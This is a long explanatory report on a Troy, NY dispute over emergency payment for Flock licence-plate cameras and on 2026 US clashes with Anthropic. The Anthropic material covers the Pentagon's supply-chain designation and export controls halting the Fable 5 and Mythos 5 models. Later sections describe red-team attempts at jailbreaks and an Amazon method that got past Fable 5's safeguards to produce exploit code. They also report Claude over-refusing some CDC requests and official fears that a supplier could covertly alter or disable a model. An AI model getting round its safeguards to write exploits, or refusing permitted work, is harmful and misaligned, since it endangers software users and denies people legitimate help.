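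Reports differ on when the old contract ended. Shrestha's story on the residents gave March 19, probably by mistake, since that was the date of the hearing. Simmons, reporting on that night's meeting, gave March 31. The length of the renewal is also unclear. The terms set it at one year or the length on the order form, whichever was longer, so a two-year order form would extend the contract to the end of March 2028.

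### The declaration of April 1

On March 31 Mantello announced that the council had missed its deadline to vote, according to WGNA (2026). The next day, Steele said the council would direct the city auditor not to pay Flock. She argued that the renewal was invalid because city leaders had not had enough notice. Some accounts, including American Immigration Council and IRIS's *Troy, NY City Council Moves to Defund Flock License Plate Readers* (2026), date this direction to the March 19 meeting. Mantello declared a public emergency on the evening of April 1 and used it to pay Flock about $78,000.

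Mantello argued that if the city did not pay, Flock might remove the cameras and could still hold the city liable for the money. She accused the council of overstepping by withholding funds from a contract already in effect, and of "holding public safety hostage". DeWolf supported her, telling reporters that the system worked "fantastic" and that he knew of nobody it had harmed, according to Police1's *N.Y. mayor's emergency order to keep ALPR program active*. Steele replied that a mayor could not spend taxpayers' money through an emergency declaration "when no such conditions exist".

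Mantello's point about liability is a good reason to pay the bill but a poor reason to declare an emergency. If the renewal was valid, the city owed Flock the money, and Flock could have sued for it like any other supplier. If the renewal was invalid, the city owed nothing, and Mantello was making a new purchase of more than $35,000 without the council's approval. Either way, the $78,000 bill did not put anyone in danger, so the emergency had to rest on the risk of losing the cameras.

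### What the charter allows

Mantello relied on a single paragraph of Troy's charter, which covers "conflagration, riot, storm, earthquake, or other unusual peril to the lives or properties" of citizens. The mayor must then declare an emergency and summon the city's forces to protect people. The mayor may also "employ such other persons" as the work requires, and the expenses are "proper charges against the City". The mayor must notify the council president immediately, but the paragraph set no time limit and gave the council no vote.

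The sentence on expenses best supports the payment, because it lets a mayor commit city money without the usual approval. The word "employ" might also cover a company that runs cameras. But both provisions apply only once there is an emergency. Judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those listed, and this list is of sudden disasters. Shootings and car thefts are serious, but dealing with them is a police department's normal work. Troy's police had also managed without Flock until 2021, although Barker said they had used some kind of plate reader for more than 17 years.

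If the possible loss of a police tool counts as an "unusual peril", it is hard to see what would limit the power. A mayor could declare an emergency whenever the council declined to pay for radios or overtime. Mantello had already used the clause freely. At one council meeting, an activist read out a list of her earlier emergencies, including one to demolish a decrepit hot dog restaurant. Mantello defended those declarations, and a decrepit building can be a more direct physical danger than the loss of a police tool.

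Mantello also could have resisted without declaring an emergency. The charter lets the mayor veto council resolutions, except those on the council's own procedures and appointments. If the direction to the auditor was a resolution subject to veto, she could have vetoed it, though a council of seven Democrats would probably have overridden her. If it was less formal, its legal force is doubtful, and she could have asked a court to rule on it.

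### The lawsuit and the May compromise

The council sued Mantello on May 11 in Rensselaer County Supreme Court, which in New York is a trial court. It sued under Article 78, the state's procedure for asking a judge to undo an official's action. The council argues that Mantello abused her powers and improperly authorized the payment, and it also asks the judge to nullify the contract renewal. Mantello called the suit "frivolous". She told Gowen that the emergency would remain in force and that the cameras were never coming down.

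Meanwhile the two sides negotiated over how the police could use the cameras. McKee's bill, Local Law 3, would have required the police to delete most data after 48 hours, audit the system every year and limit what they shared with other agencies. Mantello called the bill "a gift to criminals". The police objected mainly to the 48-hour limit, because victims sometimes take several days to report a crime or remember something useful.

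Later in May the city adopted many of the bill's other rules as policy, according to *Troy officials move toward Flock cameras compromise* (Shrestha, 2026). The police would give the mayor and council an annual audit. The police could not use the cameras for immigration enforcement or to monitor protests and other activity protected by the First Amendment. They could share data only with agencies in New York State, case by case, and federal agencies would have no access.

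McKee welcomed the policy but said it was no substitute for a law because it was not binding, according to WAMC's *Troy council pauses action on proposal regulating use of Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). The council still agreed to set its bill aside for 60 days while the police audited their own use of the cameras. Mantello hoped the audit would show members how critical the cameras were. She had already paid Flock, and the cameras kept running during the pause.

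### The police audit

The audit came out in July. DeWolf said it found the cameras "very useful" for deterring and investigating crime, and he opposed further restrictions, according to WAMC's *Flock cameras are 'very useful,' Troy police chief says after audit* (2026). Before the March hearing, Shea had asked how cameras could deter people who did not know they were there. McKee called the audit incomplete, and Mantello disagreed. Ashley (2026) reported in *Rollout of Troy Flock camera audit leads to arguments, accusations* that officials were soon arguing over whether it was good enough.

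Opponents spray-painted messages on City Hall in May. In July someone damaged several cameras, and the city said the damage was deliberate (Ashley, 2026, *Flock cameras damaged in Troy*).

At a special meeting on August 20, police officials explained why the audit contained many anecdotes and little data. They said a camera often supplies only one piece of a case, and the officer who runs a search may not be the one who closes the case, so tracing every success would be "cumbersome." These are fair points about how detectives work, but the police had been asking the city to treat the loss of the cameras as an emergency, and the 60-day audit did not produce a figure for how many cases would have gone unsolved without them. Like Denver's arrest figures, Barker's earlier statement that detectives used the cameras in almost every investigation shows only how often they used them.

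A week before that meeting, Flock announced that it would cut the default time it stores data to seven days, starting by January 1, 2027 (Ashley, 2026, *Troy mayor looks 'forward to discussing' Flock Safety policy changes*). Troy's police said seven days was too short. At the meeting, council member Shikole Struber, who works in cybersecurity, said she had found no written guarantee that Flock would delete Troy's data if the city ended its contract (WAMC, 2026, *Flock audit convo marks progress*). The council went back to amending McKee's bill.

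### Two vetoes and two overrides

Struber then sponsored a law on the emergency power, and the council passed it 7–0 in September. It replaced the charter's paragraph with three and a half pages of procedure, let the council cancel a mayor's declaration, and required the mayor to report emergency orders on the city's website and by email. Struber took most of the text from New York's law on local emergencies. She said she had often asked herself over the previous 18 months why an emergency justified spending public money without the usual process.

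The council applied the law to emergencies already in effect, so it covered the April declaration. Mantello called the law "nothing more than a political power play" and pointed out that she had inherited the powers it took away. She vetoed it, *Troy mayor vetoes law that would restrict ability to declare emergencies* (Ashley, 2026) reported on September 15. The council overrode the veto two days later, according to *Troy council limits mayor's power to declare public emergencies* (Shrestha, 2026).

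The council's new power to cancel an emergency resembles the power over national emergencies that Congress lost after the *Chadha* ruling. Even if a Troy mayor can veto a cancellation, the council has two more votes than it needs to override the veto.

In October the council also overrode Mantello's veto of its law on the cameras. The law limits how the police may use plate readers but does not ban them. Unlike the May policy, it cannot be changed by a mayor alone.

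### The New York City jail ruling

In the closest recent precedent, the New York City Council voted 39–7 in December 2023 to ban solitary confinement in city jails. Mayor Eric Adams vetoed the ban, known as Local Law 42, and the council overrode him 42–9 in January 2024. On July 27, the day before the law was due to take effect, Adams declared an emergency and suspended much of it. He argued that the jails lacked the staff to carry it out safely and that it would prevent them from restraining some dangerous prisoners. He then reissued the suspension every five days.

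New York City's council and public advocate sued in December 2024. Justice Jeffrey Pearlman of the Supreme Court, New York County, ruled for them on June 30, 2025, in *Council of the City of N.Y. v Adams* (2025). He began with section 24 of the state's Executive Law, which lets a local chief executive declare an emergency after "a disaster, rioting, catastrophe, or similar public emergency", or when one seems about to happen. The executive can then suspend local laws that get in the way of the response.

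Citing a 1985 appeals court ruling, *Prospect v. Cohalan*, Pearlman explained that a mayor may act alone in an emergency because a legislature would be too slow, but that planning for emergencies is the legislature's job. New York City's council had debated the jail ban for years and had changed it in response to the city's jail officials. Pearlman called this "precisely the opposite" of the situation that justifies emergency powers. The veto is a mayor's "single tool" for stopping a bill, and the council had overridden Adams's veto.

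The judge accepted that Adams had a rational case on safety. But a rational reason can justify an official's decision only if the law allows that kind of decision, and the judge found that it did not.

Adams also said he had to act because a federal court monitor, who oversees the jails, doubted that the city could carry out the ban safely by the deadline. Pearlman answered that Adams should have asked the federal judge in that case for an order, and that if the ban could not take effect without the monitor's approval, the deadline was hardly an emergency. He canceled Adams's orders and barred new ones aimed at keeping the law from taking effect, but left open whether some other crisis could justify suspending parts of it.

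### How far the ruling reaches Troy

| | New York City | Troy |
|---|---|---|
| What the council had done | Passed a law and overrode the mayor's veto | Tabled a renewal and told the auditor not to pay |
| Source of the mayor's power | State Executive Law | City charter |
| What the mayor did with it | Suspended much of the law | Paid a contractor about $78,000 |
| Time limit | Five days per order, renewable | None in the charter paragraph |
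| Result in court | Judge canceled the orders in June 2025 | Case still open |

Mantello has a better position than Adams in one respect, because she was not suspending a law. As of April 2026, Troy's council had not passed any law on the cameras. She can say that she was carrying out an existing contract, which is an executive's job, and that the council was interfering. Pearlman's point about the veto is not a direct answer to that argument.

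His point about time applies to Troy. The council was already considering the contract, and Mantello's administration had the document and could see well in advance when it would end. Nothing that happened on April 1 was too sudden for the seven council members to meet and vote on. The emergency came from the council's refusal to pay, much as New York City's emergency came from a law its own council had passed.

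The outcome could also depend on whether Mantello's power comes from state law or the city charter. New York City Council's *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law* (2024) lists the measures that the state law allows in an emergency, such as curfews, street closures and shelters. Paying for a year of camera service does not much resemble any of them. Mantello can answer that the charter gave her a separate, looser power, with its own sentence on expenses. A judge in Rensselaer County would have to decide whether a charter can do that, and whether "unusual peril" covers more than the disasters in the state law. Another trial court's decision does not bind that judge, but *Prospect* carries more weight because New York's highest court affirmed it.

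Undoing the emergency's effects is harder in Troy. When Pearlman canceled Adams's orders, the suspension of the jail law ended with them. If a judge cancels Mantello's emergency, or the council does so under its new power, Flock will still have its money and may still have a valid renewal. That is why the council also asked the court to void the contract.

Mantello's legal position got worse in October. If she declared an emergency now to suspend the council's camera restrictions, she would be doing almost exactly what Adams did, since both laws passed over a veto.

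The lawsuit was still open in September, WAMC reported, and there was no ruling by early December. The cameras were in use in August, and nothing since then suggests the city has taken them down. If the renewal lasts one year, the city has until March 1, 2027 to notify Flock that it does not want another renewal. The charter makes the mayor responsible for executing contracts, so the notice would probably have to come from Mantello's administration. The council could try to require the notice by law, but it would need five votes to override her again.

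## AI policy by executive order and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

Troy's council eventually put its rules for license plate cameras into law, but Congress has passed no general law on artificial intelligence. Presidents have filled much of the gap with executive orders, sometimes by stretching statutes written for other purposes. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use one of those statutes, the Defense Production Act, to make the AI company Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms.

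### The 2023 reporting requirement

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies on how to handle AI, which a president can do without a new statute. The part that bound private companies relied on the Defense Production Act. It required anyone training a very large model to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, more than any model was known to have used at the time.

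One section of the act lets the president collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can meet defense needs. The Commerce Department had mostly used it for one-time surveys of particular industries, and critics thought a standing duty to report on a commercial technology went too far. Supporters answered that the wording is broad and that reporting is a light burden compared with needing a license. The department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

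### The 2025 order against state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans rewrote this moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Supporters feared that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in competing with China. Opponents, including many Republican state officials, objected that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the moratorium, and an attempt to revive it in the annual defense bill failed late that year.

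On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and directed the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband money. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways federal rules might override state ones, and called for a draft bill to send to Congress.

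The order could not cancel any state law. Federal law overrides state law, but a president's order does so only if it rests on a power that Congress or the Constitution has granted. The task force therefore has to persuade judges, one state law at a time, that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal rule.

The 99–1 Senate vote is a bigger problem for the order's broadband condition than for its provision on suing states. The attorney general could already sue states, and the Senate did not vote to stop that. The broadband condition, however, resembles the one the senators struck out. A state that lost money could argue that Congress had considered and rejected this very condition, which would put the president in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power.

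The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. Congress had still not passed a moratorium on state AI laws by early December, so those laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or the state changes them.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The company got clearance for top secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). National security customers used a special version, Claude Gov, under terms that were looser than the public's and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in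 which weapons attack without human control.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording go into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

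Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the company's limits on weapons and surveillance. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept Anthropic's terms.

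Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

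No legislature had objected to the military's use of Claude. Congress had set no rules for the two uses in dispute, so the deal's only explicit ban on them was in Anthropic's contract.

### Whether the Defense Production Act could compel Claude

The Defense Production Act's power to seize property, which Truman's lawyers had called too cumbersome for the steel dispute, expired in 1953. The act still lets the president pay companies to expand production, and it lets him collect information from them, as Biden's order did. Its best-known power, over priorities, lets the president make a company accept defense orders and fill them ahead of its other work. This power applies to "any person he finds to be capable of their performance". A company that willfully refuses commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

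The Pentagon routinely uses priority orders, mostly to get parts and equipment faster. Whether such orders could have given Hegseth what he wanted depends on what he would have ordered.

The simpler order would have been for the same Claude Gov without the two prohibitions. Anthropic could clearly have filled it, since it already supplied Claude Gov and deleting two clauses takes no engineering. The act also covers services, including work incidental to the development or use of critical technology. The company's best answer is in the Commerce Department's regulations, which let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that the two prohibitions were such terms, since it had applied them to the military from the start. The government could reply that this exception is meant for ordinary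 commercial terms such as price and credit, and that the department can rewrite its regulations.

An order to retrain Claude would have been much harder to defend. Training shapes what a model will agree to do, so even under a contract with no restrictions, the military could have received a model that declined some requests. The same regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude trained to do what Anthropic had decided against would arguably be a new product. The government could respond that the act's definition of services includes the word "development". But a priority power mainly lets the government have its orders filled first, and no president is known to have used it to change what software refuses to do.

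Anthropic could also have argued that choosing how its model responds is constitutionally protected speech, a question the Supreme Court has not settled for AI. After the tariff ruling of February 20, 2026, it could have added that three justices want clear permission from Congress before a president claims a major new power under an old emergency law. Overall, the government had a respectable argument for overriding the contract terms but a poor one for ordering changes to the model.

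Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. The 2018 renewal ran to September 30, 2025, so any use of the priority power since then has depended on a further extension. Members who oppose compelling AI companies can try to narrow the power at each renewal.

Hegseth never invoked the act against Anthropic, and no court has ruled on whether he could have.

### The directives of February 27

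Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during that time.

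A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Although he had in effect declared Claude too dangerous for the military to rely on, the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the military found a replacement.

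Agencies began to comply that day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department officials told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, under two laws that Congress had written to protect government systems from tampering.

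| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, September 25, 2026 |
| Position afterward | Set aside, with a government appeal expected | In force, with Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

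The designations were narrower than Hegseth's post. Justice Department lawyers later told the San Francisco court that the designation under section 3252 did not stop military contractors from using Claude in their other work, or even as a tool for writing software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

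### The government's case

The Pentagon's main justification is in a four-page memorandum dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael argued that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, so the military would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He argued that the company could disable the model or change its behavior if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines.

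He had specific reasons to doubt Anthropic. According to Michael, its leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

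The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

Many people who dislike Hegseth's methods would accept the principle behind these complaints, that elected officials and the laws Congress passes should decide what the military does, rather than a company's terms of service. A commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask a supplier for permission. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, also warned of the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

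That is a convincing reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The company objects to being labeled a national security threat under laws aimed at sabotage. The government argues that ending only its own contract would have left Claude inside products that other contractors sell to the military, although Michael's memorandum did not mention that problem.

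### The March injunction and the April refusal

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the 2018 law go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The rest of the dispute could go to a trial judge, so Anthropic needed two cases and filed both on March 9.

The trial judge, Rita Lin in San Francisco, ruled first. On March 26 she suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching lawfully to another company. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

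On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI during an active military conflict. MeriTalk reported that the designation still blocked contractors from using Claude on defense contracts. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

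The same three judges heard the case on May 19. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth on supply risk, and Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticized the designation.

### The August ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic in the San Francisco case on August 27. By then the government had largely abandoned its most alarming claim, which Michael had put in writing in March, that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic had presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using.

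The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin found that many software suppliers could do the same, and that only its public criticism set Anthropic apart. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She read this as referring to covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

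Lin also found that the designation was retaliation for speech. In his memorandum, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that raised the risk. At a hearing in July, Lin had asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Officials' actions undercut their stated fears about Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply the military before calling it a threat. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Ordering a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military makes little sense unless the suspicion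 is mild, though a government can reasonably depend on a supplier it distrusts, and may be worried because it depends on it.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped a safeguard that Congress put in section 3252. The secretary must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. He sent them six identical letters that explained neither. The government conceded that no statute authorized his ban on all business with Anthropic.

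Lin rejected Anthropic's argument, based on the steel seizure case, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. She held that the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his own constitutional authority. She relied instead on the First Amendment, due process and the limits of the 2010 law, so she did not decide how far a president can go in directing what the government buys. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

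### The September ruling and the request for a rehearing

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, joined by Rao, noted that the 2018 law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and read it to cover a supplier acting openly and in good faith.

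Katsas replied to the evidence that Anthropic cannot access an installed model by saying that the company shapes Claude's behavior through training each time it makes a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". He accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break without investigating every contractor's use of Claude. The department had cited urgency to skip advance notice, but the majority found that any error was harmless because the department sent Anthropic its reasons on March 19 and considered the company's response before refusing in June to reverse its decision.

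On free speech, the majority held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. The order of events partly supports this. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept buying Claude, and Hegseth first threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal. But newspapers were already covering the dispute by then. The majority's account also fits poorly with a memorandum that listed hostile press statements as a source of risk.

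Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and subversive because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk getting the same label.

She identifies the main weakness in the majority's reading, which is that every AI company shapes its models through training and so "manipulates" its product in Katsas's sense. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. But if courts accept those findings as readily as the majority did, the Pentagon can threaten exclusion in any negotiation over an AI contract.

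The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, whose definition is narrower, so the two rulings about the statutes are formally compatible. But the 2018 law gives the Pentagon much of what Lin took away, because it keeps Claude out of the department's systems, including those its contractors work on. It does not restore Trump's order to all other agencies or Hegseth's ban on any business with Anthropic.

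On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a technology trade group, complained that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

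*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the case, though full courts rarely do so. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive. If it declines to rehear this one, Anthropic can still go to the Supreme Court, and the designation stays in force unless a court suspends it or the Pentagon withdraws it.

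Both supply chain laws govern only what the government and its contractors buy. Officials needed another tool to restrict models that Anthropic sells to everyone else, and in 2026 they used export controls against two of them.

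## The 2026 halt of two Anthropic models and the government's release reviews

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that halted two models customers were already using, although Congress had not voted to restrict them. Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models. The halt was the opposite of the earlier cases, in which an executive kept a technology running after a legislature had objected to it.

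### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions access to a model called Mythos. The company considered it too risky to distribute widely because it was so good at finding software flaws, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). By early June about 200 firms had access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program meant to help them find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

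Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a review process for "covered frontier models". A frontier model is at least as capable as the best models of its time. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency would set the exact threshold using classified tests of how well models can hack.

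Under the planned process, a developer could ask the government whether an unreleased model was covered. If it was, the developer could let agencies examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would help choose those partners. The order contained no penalty for developers that declined.

Section 3(c) added that nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protected developers less than it seemed to, because it limited only what agencies could do under that section, and another clause preserved their existing powers under other laws. The order also created no legally enforceable rights, so a company could not have sued to enforce the disclaimer.

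The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary review would leave gaps if major developers declined or if the criteria covered too few models. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, worried instead that the order relied on broad executive discretion to get around ordinary rulemaking. Heath published the piece on June 8, four days before the Commerce Department used the broad discretion it already had.

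### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. When a classifier blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

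The government had reason to care how well those safeguards worked, because they were the main difference between a public product and a model that Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Before the launch, American and British government testers and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

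Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. Anthropic described it as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

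Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model, whether in the United States or abroad. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specifics about the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

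The document was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license for a named item. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about sales to particular customers in China. It does not publish them, and they often precede a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found the method familiar but the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner.

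### Why a rule about foreign nationals reached everyone

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Anthropic could have blocked users by location, but location does not reveal citizenship. The letter took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all customers that night. Its other models kept running. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown shortly after midnight.

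Reddie noted that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. A worldwide outage puts more pressure on officials than a partial one. But Anthropic would have had trouble keeping the models on even for American companies, since many of them employ foreign nationals. When the government let some organizations use the models again two weeks later, it had to explicitly exempt their foreign employees.

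### The talks and the two later letters

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting with officials almost daily. On Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Four House members, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. Their letter (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) neither endorsed nor condemned the restriction. They asked twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who would decide when access could return and by what criteria. They requested answers by June 26, though the letter could not compel a reply.

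On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the more dangerous version of the model, came back first, which makes sense because the government could vet a short list of infrastructure operators but not the general public.

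Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back the next day. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), he wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models".

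The last promise went well beyond the problem Amazon had found. The June 12 letter concerned two models, but the agreement that ended its restrictions covered every model Anthropic might release later. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. It was still coordinating with the government on wider access to Mythos 5 after the license requirement ended.

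The technical fix was a new classifier. Anthropic reported that it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When Anthropic tested the Amazon findings, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

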